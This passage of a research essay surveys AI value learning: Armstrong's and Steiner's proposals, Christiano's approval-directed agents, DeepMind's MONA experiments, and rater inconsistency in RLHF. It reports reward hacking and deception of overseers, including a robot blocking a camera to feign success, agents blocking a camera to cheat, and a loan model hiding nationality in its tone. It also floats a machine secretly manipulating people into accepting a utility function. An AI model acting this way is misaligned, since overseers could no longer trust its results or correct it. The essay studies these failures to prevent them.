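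In the discussion that followed, another writer argued that the real problem is generalisation, which machine learning has to solve anyway. A machine could find every reasonable way to extend a person's judgments, generate cases where these conflict, and ask her about them. Steiner replied that generalising can mean different things. A program that learns to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary may do well on new handwriting and still fail on 33. How a value extends also depends on how one describes it. Someone who wants to be "healthy" might be willing to become a cyborg, but someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would not, even though both would choose the same treatments today. Asking about disputed cases would help with the smoker's vaccine, but would help less in situations so strange that she had no reliable answer.

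Armstrong himself pointed out that if a machine tells someone, "This is what you really prefer," she will very likely say no, just because a machine told her. He classed this refusal as a gratification, since she is objecting to how she got the utility function, not to its content. He suggested involving people in building the function so that they are more willing to accept it. He also suggested that, if the function were clearly safe, the machine might subtly manipulate people into accepting it.

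One reader asked why the machine shouldn't let people change the function when they disagreed with it, since they would rebel more and trust the machine less if they discovered the manipulation. This seems right, but a more basic problem is that someone who objects to having her preferences imposed on her would object at least as strongly to a machine that imposed them secretly. A function that included this preference about process would penalize the manipulation. Letting her revise the function avoids the conflict, although she may change it on a bad day.

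### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five essays, develops an alternative that doesn't need a final utility function. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what people want once somebody tries hard to maximise it. In Steiner's example, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from their pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces.

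Steiner thinks people have no single true set of values. This conflicts with how people often apply the law to AI, which is to assume that a machine learns a slightly different set of values from a person's true ones, and that the small differences become disastrous when the machine pursues its version hard enough. To infer any values from a human being, one has to choose how to model her, including what to do when she wants different things at different times. For example, everything Frankfurt's addict does can fit both a model in which he wants the drug and one in which he wants to be free of it but suffers from a compulsion.

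Steiner therefore proposes that a machine should keep and compare many models of a person. A good model should predict her behaviour well for its complexity, but that isn't enough, because she may also care how others model her. The smoker would rather have a machine treat her craving as an affliction than as one of her goals. The machine should learn this meta-preference and favour models that are consistent with it.

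The proposal is circular, since the machine needs a model of the smoker to find out which model she prefers. Steiner accepts this in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in the series, and acknowledges that the machine's conclusions may depend on its starting point. Designers have to choose that starting point, at least by telling the machine to learn the values of people and not of evolution. Similarly, the result for the academic with cyclic preferences depended on which comparisons she considered first.

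Steiner also wants machines to be cautious when the models disagree. Suppose a machine uses ten models of someone's taste to choose her dinner. Nine rate a strange new dish 2, and the last rates it 1,000. The average is (9 × 2 + 1,000) ÷ 10 = 101.8, so the dish beats a familiar meal that every model rates 7. If the machine instead uses the lowest rating for each meal, the familiar one wins by 7 to 2. Averaging might make sense if one model were true and the machine didn't know which. Steiner thinks that none of them is, and that when they disagree this much, the idea of the person's preferences no longer makes sense.

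A reader objected that new technology will make the future unlike the past, so sometimes every option will be unfamiliar. Caution is then a weaker guide, because it can help a machine avoid choosing options for their abnormal ratings but can't determine how much unfamiliarity is acceptable.

Another reader argued that Steiner had shown only that true values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. Steiner answered that he mainly opposed the assumption that one can judge a machine by comparing its results with a person's actual utility function. The planner–reward result supports this narrower point, because even if the smoker had a true utility function, a machine couldn't check its guesses against it by watching her.

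Steiner and Armstrong agree that people construct Armstrong's utility function rather than discover it, and Steiner credits Armstrong with many of the ideas in the series. They disagree mainly about what to do next. Armstrong wants to build an imperfect function with existing methods, while Steiner first wants better ways of learning whole models of people. Steiner's approach suits the smoker better where her preferences are incomplete, because the models of her can continue to conflict. But a machine still has to act, and Steiner lists how to plan with the inferred values as an unsolved problem.

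### From proposals to tests

Neither proposal is a working system. Armstrong's robot is a calculation with invented weights, and he hoped to replace it with a real machine-learning agent. He also suggested running the synthesis in complicated artificial environments to see whether the results matched what people expected. Steiner describes his series as a way of thinking about bad behaviour by AI, not as a solution. Its unsolved problems include how to elicit meta-preferences and how to turn them into changes in the learning procedure.

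Researchers have worked on narrower versions of the inference problem by assuming more about the planner. Evans and colleagues gave a program a list of possible biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and had it infer a person's biases and preferences together. This could help with a smoker who gives in because she puts more weight on tonight's cigarette than on next year's health, but only if that bias is on the list. Another method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong called it a promising first try, but their result still applies, because starting close to rationality is itself a normative assumption.

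More recent work deals with false beliefs. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what a human evaluator believes an AI system has done, so that the machine can interpret her feedback correctly. Their analysis of how such models help to infer values is theoretical. *Goodhart: Endgame* mentions an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball, and it fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. A machine that assumed they had seen everything would infer that they liked the trick, while one that accounted for what they could see would infer that they wanted the robot to pick up the ball and thought it had.

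## How does judging actions by approval make room for meta-preferences?

Armstrong and Steiner both start by asking what a person values. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the more modest question of what she would approve of a machine doing next. If a machine judges its actions by what the smoker would approve of, she can object to a locked cupboard without anyone having to define force or work out how much she minds being forced.

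### Choosing the action with the highest rating

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano's essay on the proposal, describes a machine called Arthur and its overseer, a person called Hugh. Before it acts, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R(a) is Hugh's rating of action a on a scale from 0 to 1, Arthur chooses the action that maximises

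E[R(a)]

A machine that maximises a utility function over outcomes instead takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest expected utility.

Hugh rarely has to rate an action himself, because Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate it after, for example, a few hours of thought. One person can therefore oversee many machines, and Arthur can predict the ratings of an imagined Hugh who has more time, computers and advisers than the real one.

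Suppose that the smoker oversees a machine with three options:

| Action | Chance that she quits | Her rating on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Lock up her cigarettes | 90% | 0.1 |
| Remind her that she wants to quit | 30% | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 10% | 0.4 |

A machine whose only goal is that she quits will lock up the cigarettes. An approval-directed machine will remind her instead, because she accepts that method, even though its success rate is 60 percentage points lower. The earlier utility function, with its values of 4, 0 and −3, would also reject the locked cupboard, but only after somebody had decided what counts as force. With the approval-directed machine, she judges the cupboard herself. She may dislike losing the choice, the distrust it implies, or not being asked, and any of these lowers her rating without the designer needing to know which it was.

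Her wish not to crave cigarettes can affect her approval ratings in the same way. She might rate the offer of a drug that removes the craving at 0.9 if she wants to be free of temptation, but at 0.3 if she wants to be someone who turns cigarettes down.

Ratings can also accommodate gaps in a person's preferences. The graduate who can't rank teaching and engineering might give 0.3 to a machine that recommends either job, and 0.9 to one that explains the differences and leaves the decision to her. This requires her to rank the machine's possible actions but not the two careers.

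The method avoids part of the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong found, because an approval-directed machine doesn't need to split a person's behaviour into her values and her mistakes. The rating the smoker would give a locked cupboard is part of her behaviour, and the absurd explanations of that behaviour all predict the same rating as the sensible one. But choosing to act on her considered ratings, rather than on her purchases or her doctor's advice, is still a normative assumption. It will seem wrong to anyone who thinks people often approve of things that are bad for them.

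### What does the overseer have to know?

A person judging how good a possible future is might have to evaluate a world as strange to her as ours would be to the first farmers. Christiano argued that this would take extreme reflection, perhaps enough to make her a different person. Judging an action is easier because she needs only the information the machine has.

He illustrated this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the diamond is in box B, but the machine's evidence gives a 70% chance that it is in box A. A machine that served a person's idealised wishes, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, would have to find out where the diamond was. An overseer who only rates actions can approve of opening box A. If she has the same evidence as the machine and thinks about it for at least as long, the machine can choose a box as well by predicting her rating as by predicting where the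 diamond is.

That condition is hard to meet when a machine has information that its overseer lacks. Suppose the machine has information that a nicotine patch reacts badly with the smoker's medicine. If she doesn't know this, she may give a high rating to the suggestion that she use a patch, even though it will harm her. The machine has to predict what she would say if she knew about the reaction, and she has to be able to understand the reaction.

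*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, an essay from 2026, raises two practical difficulties. (IDA is Christiano's method for building more capable overseers with the help of AI.) A person considers several plans a second, so a capable machine might need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human could supply that many, so the machine would have to use a learned substitute for her judgment, which may differ from what she would say. The substitute would also be limited by what she knows. If the machine had an idea in physics that she had never heard of, a faithful imitation of her couldn't judge whether it was worth trying.

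Christiano accepted that these machines have only as much foresight as their users. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he suggested that users could keep up by relying on other machines of the same kind, and that it would be fine for a person to take days to check a decision that a machine made in seconds. This is plausible for a machine that helps someone stop smoking, but less so for one that does years of scientific work in a week.

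He saw two advantages that might outweigh the drawback. The first is that designers lock in very little. A machine with a fixed utility function will keep following it even if its designers left something out. The smoker, for example, has never considered a vaccine that makes cigarettes unpleasant. With an approval-directed machine, nobody has to work out how she values the vaccine until a doctor offers her one.

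Mistakes should also be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly too, but it won't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values against his will. Christiano compared the right interpretation of a person's wishes to a point inside a large crater. A machine that lands anywhere in the crater will understand that it should ask her what to do and not manipulate her, and her answers will gradually lead it to that point.

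"Mild" may understate the problem. If the machine wrongly predicts that the smoker would rate locking her cupboard at 0.9, it will lock the cupboard. This mistake is easy to correct, because once she complains, the machine predicts a low rating for keeping the cupboard locked and opens it. Correction helps much less when an action can't be undone.

### How should a person rate a risk?

Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, then:

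- Driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.
- Turning back has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Arthur drives across, although hardly anyone would accept a 1% chance of death to avoid a detour. The ratings record which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

Arbital gives two remedies, and Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate actions by how they look given what Arthur knows, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He can also make his ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be. For example, he could give 1 to crossing safely, 0.995 to turning back and 0 to crossing when the bridge collapses. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur turns back.

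These graded ratings are effectively expected utilities. By rating the detour at 0.995, Hugh accepts up to a 0.5% risk of collapse. A person whose attitudes to risk violate the independence axiom can't express those attitudes through such ratings.

Someone who makes Allais's choices on purpose can keep both of them if she rates each gamble as a whole, given what the machine knows. She could give a high rating to taking the certain million in one problem and to taking the 10% chance of $5 million in the other. The machine would follow both ratings without trying to reconcile them. But it would have to describe each gamble to her or predict her rating accurately, and she would have to judge the probabilities sensibly.

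### When every step is approved but the result is not

Arthur's own reasoning consists of many small decisions, such as which calculation to do next. If Arthur made these decisions based on what helped it predict Hugh, it would have an internal goal after all. Christiano proposed letting Hugh's approval guide the small decisions too. He argued that individual steps that Hugh rates highly lead to overall behaviour that Hugh would approve of, "if Hugh is coherent".

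That condition is doubtful, given how people choose in experiments. Suppose the smoker's machine can put pressure on her at any of ten levels. At the lowest levels it gives gentle reminders, at the middle ones it delays her orders, and at level 10 it locks the cupboard. Each level adds 8 percentage points to her chance of quitting, which she values at 8 points. From the total, she subtracts n² points for the pressure at level n.

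| Level of pressure | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of quitting | 10% | 18% | 34% | 42% | 50% | 58% | 90% |
| Gain over level 0 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 80 |
| Cost of the pressure | 0 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 100 |
| Gain minus cost | 0 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 | −20 |

Level 4 is best for her. But suppose that, like the people in Tversky's account who ignored small differences in the odds, she ignores any difference in pressure that takes away less than 20 points. The first step takes away 1 point, the second 3, and the tenth 19, so at each step she sees a gain of 8 points and no loss. She approves all ten and ends up with a locked cupboard, 20 points worse off than at the start. If the machine had proposed the locked cupboard at the start, she would have compared a gain of 80 points with a loss of 100 and refused.

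She prefers each level to the one before but prefers level 0 to level 10, so her preferences form a cycle. Someone with transitive preferences can't end up in this position unless her ranking changes. A machine that accepted each swap the academic approved of would waste her money on the corrupt dean in the same way.

One remedy is to ask her about the whole plan, since she would reject a plan to go to level 10. But a reader of Christiano's essay objected that if Arthur searched through every possible sequence of actions, it would find one whose description brainwashed Hugh into approving. Judging one action at a time is appealing partly because it narrows that search, but it also lets the pressure build up unnoticed.

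A compromise is to have her keep judging single steps but show her the levels she has already been at. When the machine proposes level 6, she can compare it with level 3 as well as level 5. Compared with level 3, she loses 27 points and gains only 24, so she refuses. She stays at level 5, one point short of the best result. This resembles Thornley's policy of never accepting something worse than an option one has already turned down. It also means overruling one of her judgments, because she still approves of the step from level 5 to level 6 when she considers it alone. The designer has to decide that the comparison with level 3 matters more.

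Memory doesn't help if her standards change. After a month of delayed orders, she may sincerely think a locked cupboard wouldn't be much of an imposition.

Christiano recognised that a machine whose parts each follow Hugh's approval differs from one whose overall behaviour does. He saw this as an advantage, because many small approved decisions could add up to something too clever for Hugh to have judged. But the smoker's ten steps add up in the same way, and she needs some check on their combined effect.

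### Whose reflection?

Christiano's procedure relies on reflection, so it may share the problems of the ideal-reflection claim. He acknowledged on Arbital that the answer to "What would I say if I thought for a very long time?" might be surprising. After thinking that long, a person might care less about the real world or decide that she was living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what she would say after a few hours at her desk under normal conditions, which leaves less time for her values to change.

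Armstrong limited his method to short questions because what someone wants can change within even a few hours. But a person may need more time than a short question allows to notice that a series of small steps ends in a locked cupboard.

One critic pointed out in an online discussion that an approval-directed machine still has to learn what "considered at length" means and which version of the person should do the considering. Suppose the smoker would rate ordering cigarettes at 0.1 at nine in the morning and 0.7 at nine in the evening. If the machine asks her which rating to follow, she gives the rule "always wait until morning" 0.8 in the morning and 0.2 in the evening. Her ratings of the rule conflict in the same way, so the designer has to choose between her morning and evening judgments.

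So the problem of idealised values comes back in a smaller form. The designer is deciding which of the smoker's moods should determine tonight's order, and if the choice is wrong, the smoker can complain tomorrow. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a mistake about how to idealise people might shape the whole future.

Christiano agreed that reflection is hard to define and said that other approaches must also solve or avoid this problem. He preferred to have people actually reflect, with help from AI systems, and to train machines on those people's ratings. This replaces the philosophical question of what people would say on reflection with the practical question of how to help them think.

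### Is this still maximising a utility function?

Another reader asked whether the approach was meant to avoid goal-directed machines, since Arthur considers every action and picks the one with the highest score. Arthur does maximise a utility function in a thin sense, with Hugh's ratings of the available actions as the utilities, but in that sense so does Shah's robot that only twitches.

But the ratings don't have to come from a single fixed function over outcomes. The diner who takes the second-largest piece of cake can rate a slice high when there is a larger one on the plate and low when there isn't. Her machine follows the rating that applies, and nobody has to find a description of outcomes that makes all her ratings consistent.

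Arthur also doesn't plan to collect high ratings in the future. Suppose the smoker's machine has discovered that last month's plan failed. If it tells her, she would rate that action at 0.8, but she would be discouraged and rate its next two suggestions at 0.5 each. If it keeps quiet, which she would rate at 0.4 if she knew what it was doing, she would rate the next two suggestions at 0.9 each. A machine that maximised total approval would keep quiet, because 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.2 is more than 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.8. An approval-directed machine compares only the ratings of the two actions it can take now, 0.8 and 0.4, so it tells her.

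A machine can try to get a person's approval, or it can use her present judgment to evaluate its plans. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* finds the second kind of motivation in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and has come to take pride in his own honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by pretending to be more honest than he is. But when he considers this, he imagines how Hugh would regard the plan, and it repels him. Alex's pride is close to a meta-preference because it concerns what kind of person he is, much like the smoker's wish to be someone who turns cigarettes down.

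The example suggests that an intelligent agent can work this way, at least some of the time. The essay doesn't present it as a design for a machine. One reader of the essay worried that if the Hugh in Alex's head drifted from what is really good, nothing would correct him.

### Training a machine one step at a time

AI developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward. Training ordinarily credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. A system rewarded when the smoker quits might learn to shame her on Monday because that makes her more likely to throw her cigarettes away on Friday, even if nobody would have approved of the message.

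Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested an alternative at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and the paper cites Christiano's proposal as having a similar aim. MONA trains the system to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The system gets no credit for what actually happens after that step. It can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step makes sense. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want.

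The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An overseer model scored the tests for being correct but not for being thorough, and the program earned a reward for passing them. Ordinary training produced simple tests that were easy to pass. The programs scored well on those tests but badly on a separate, better set. MONA's programs scored lower on their own tests and higher on the better ones.
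- **Loans.** A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the rewritten version. Another model penalised any mention of nationality.
- **Boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in both boxes. MONA's agent pushed in one.

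The loan task is the closest to a process preference, because the lender wants accurate decisions but doesn't want nationality to affect them. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the swap didn't change its score.

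This is good evidence that a system trained on outcomes may find a way round a process preference, but weaker evidence that ratings can teach a system such a preference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, yet the ordinarily trained model still avoided mentioning nationality and hid it in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention it. MONA's model probably didn't use nationality because its first step received no reward from the final decision, not because the overseer disapproved.

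### What does MONA give up?

A system trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. A human overseer would have rated it low. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to collect. But they expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and they did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

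MONA also does nothing to prevent a single bad action that gets a high rating. The programming model could still write code that looks up the expected answer to each test, and a chatbot could tell people what they want to hear. MONA doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid a harmful series of actions either, because a step that earns high approval for other reasons may happen to set one up.

The results depended heavily on how the overseer arrived at the rating. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The hidden use of nationality came back, because the rewriting step was again rewarded for signalling nationality to the decision-maker. The researchers describe a range of methods. At the safest end, the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves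 of steps that would help her. At the other end, she waits to see what happens and rates the step by the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They think it will often be best for her to predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the system does next.

Christiano listed hindsight among the resources that could help an overseer, but it can distort ratings of process preferences. If the smoker rates a locked cupboard after it has made her quit, her relief may raise the rating, and the machine will learn that a good enough result excuses the method. Her objection counts in full if she rates the cupboard beforehand.

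A real overseer's ratings will be less reliable than the approval in the box task, which the researchers calculated from a policy they knew to be good. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this calculated approval with a learned overseer. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the cheating behaviour, and the approval was the difference between the two.

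| Training in the box task | Cheated | Did what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the DeepMind team's published results, so they aren't an independent replication. The third comes from a small pilot in which Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. With longer training, it might learn to do the task or to block the camera.

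## What happens when inconsistent judgments are used to train AI systems?

Chatbot developers already train their systems on people's approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single numerical score, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Such a scoring system is a utility function, so RLHF brings back a problem that judging by approval was meant to avoid.

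### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

In this model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.69 gives about 67%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The developers look for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The model applies the assumption of noisy rationality to answers instead of actions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the task as estimating an unknown utility function from noisy comparisons.

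Suppose the smoker asks a chatbot how to get through a weekend without cigarettes. Answer A is a strict plan, answer B is sympathetic, and answer C explains how nicotine works. Raters prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. To match these choices, the scores would have to satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = 0.69, r(B) − r(C) = 0.69, r(C) − r(A) = 0.69

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 2.07, so no scores can satisfy all the equations. Scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69 would fit the first two comparisons, but they would give C only a 20% chance of beating A, when it wins 67% of the time. That one large error outweighs the two good fits, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the raters had chosen at random.

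Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If every pair of answers comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average chance of beating another answer, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. In the cycle, each answer wins ⅔ of the time against one rival and ⅓ against the other, so all three average ½.

The rule can give surprising results even without a cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. A colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Those three could make blue win by pretending to like red least, which would give blue 6, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and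 colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

### Three explanations for one cycle

The same two-to-one majorities could come from quite different raters:

- **One person's inconsistency.** A single rater ranks the answers A, B, C in one mood, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third, and is in each mood equally often.
- **Disagreement.** Three raters each have one of those rankings and never change their minds.
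- **Forced choice.** One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. None of them can compare the other pairs, so they choose at random. A then beats B with a probability of (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = ⅔, and the other pairs work out the same way.

A good assistant would respond differently in each case. It could ask the moody rater how she feels today, give different answers to people who disagree, and offer all three options to someone who can't compare them. But the reward model scores the three options equally in every case, because it is trained only on the choices.

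Some developers look for cycles and remove them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form cycles and conflict with a more trusted model. This makes sense for careless mistakes, but if the raters disagree, it discards somebody's real preference, and the choice of which comparison to discard determines the winner, as with the academic's three jobs.

It is unclear how often majority preferences among real answers form cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences exactly when they contain no cycle. They also proved that with at least three raters, the chance of a cycle rapidly approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. But the second proof assumes each rater draws a ranking at random from the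 same distribution. Real raters mostly agree that a useful answer is better than nonsense, so cycles may be confined to answers of similar quality.

### How consistent are raters?

Developers rarely ask a rater the same question twice, so there is little evidence about how often raters agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Under Birnbaum's true-and-error model, that rate implies a mistake in one choice out of five. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Although the sample was small, the researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgments.

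Scores can be inconsistent too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people who rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. In 281 cases, the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, and in 16.7% of those cases the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In another dataset, a rater scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

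Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference to report, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. This classification depends heavily on the researchers' view of which texts people could have preferences about. They assumed, for example, that nobody has a settled opinion about a greeting.

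Inconsistency could matter for safety. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Their consistency doesn't make them better judges, since someone who scores almost every request 100 will also look very consistent.

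Agreement between different people is not much higher than agreement with oneself. In *TaP* (2025), raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers, above the 60–75% range the paper uses as a benchmark. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that once developers merge the ratings, they reward a chatbot as much for a decisive answer when barely half the raters agreed as when most did.

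### When people don't have to choose

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They can choose one answer or press "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Of these, 18.7% were "tie" and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third had no winner. If those visitors had been made to choose, many of their choices would probably have been close to random.

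There is no button for "I can't compare these", so someone who finds the strict plan and the sympathetic answer good in different ways has to pick one or call them a tie. But the Cornell students who refused to rank options were more often unsure which they preferred than indifferent.

An "I can't compare these" button would help developers explain the three-answer cycle. Raters who disagree would still split two to one on every pair, while raters with gaps in their preferences would give each pair one vote and two abstentions. The votes would still form a cycle in the second case, but developers would know that most raters couldn't compare the answers in each pair. To identify the moody rater, developers would have to ask the same person again on another day.

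Extra buttons, such as "both are bad", can introduce a different inconsistency. Chen and colleagues tracked pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed and found that, for the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new visitors can't fully explain the change. They attribute it to people's standards rising as chatbots improved. In 2024 the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat, so people's standard for a good enough answer shifted even though their judgments of which answer was better were stable. Developers can correct for most of this shift by having people keep judging some unchanged chatbots and measuring how the verdicts on them change.

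Forcing people to choose between answers they can't compare may also reduce their control over AI systems. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a machine that can act, do nothing, or leave the decision to a person who may switch it off. The machine has less reason to leave the decision to her if it is confident about what she wants and models her as irrational. Forced choices can make her look irrational when she simply can't compare the answers.

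### Alternatives to a single score

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep information that a single score loses. The table shows what happens to the three-answer cycle under each.

| Method | What it learns from the cycle | What the chatbot then does |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | Three equal scores | Keeps roughly the mix of answers it gave before |
| Nash learning | Each answer beats the next ⅔ of the time | Gives each answer a third of the time |
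| Two or more numbers per answer | Each answer beats the next ⅔ of the time | Depends on the rule for choosing an answer |
| Distribution of scores | A tie, or a weaker cycle | Depends on how it treats uncertain scores |

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because its predictions don't have to come from a single scale. They then trained a chatbot towards a policy, a rule for how often to give each answer, that no other policy beats more than half the time. Formally, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

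the minimum over all rivals π′ of P(π over π′)

In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium. The chatbot reaches it by giving each answer a third of the time. A rival that always gives A then wins half the time against A, ⅔ of the time against B and ⅓ of the time against C, which averages ½. The same is true of a rival that always gives B or always gives C, so no rival has an advantage. If the chatbot always gave A, a rival that always gave C would win ⅔ of the time.

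The Nash mixture is also less sensitive to small changes in who the raters are. Munos and colleagues considered three groups of people whose choices form such a cycle. A chatbot that maximises the fitted score always gives one answer if a particular group is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives a different answer if that group is slightly larger. The Nash mixture changes only a little in either case.

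In a test on summarising text, the best Nash version beat an RLHF version in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues don't claim that their Nash method is better, because a language model did the judging and the two methods had learned from different kinds of models.

Liu and colleagues showed that Nash learning mixes answers only if no single answer beats every other by a majority. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals by three to two, so Nash learning would always choose blue, which two of the five people like least. RLHF would choose red, which is nobody's last choice. Nash learning therefore protects minorities only when there is no majority favourite. Such favourites may be common, at least in comparisons of whole chatbots. In the Chatbot Arena data that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined, GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although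 the models didn't all fit into a single consistent order.

A preference model has to compare every pair of answers separately, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, x and y, and A's lead over B is

x(A)y(B) − y(A)x(B)

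This lead replaces the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. If A is (0.9, 0), B is (−0.45, 0.77) and C is (−0.45, −0.77), then A leads B by 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.69. B leads C and C leads A by the same amount, so the numbers reproduce the cycle exactly. On preference data that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, their method was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did about as well as guessing. The lists of numbers still don't determine which answer a chatbot should give. It could choose by average win rate, which leaves a three-way tie, or use the Nash mixture.

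Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. They worry about "hidden context", anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from rich families and prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students. RLHF would train the chatbot to mention the grant less, although some students badly need it. A distribution could show that the answer's value varies widely.

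One test of the method used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected answers where these aims conflicted. Penalising answers with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

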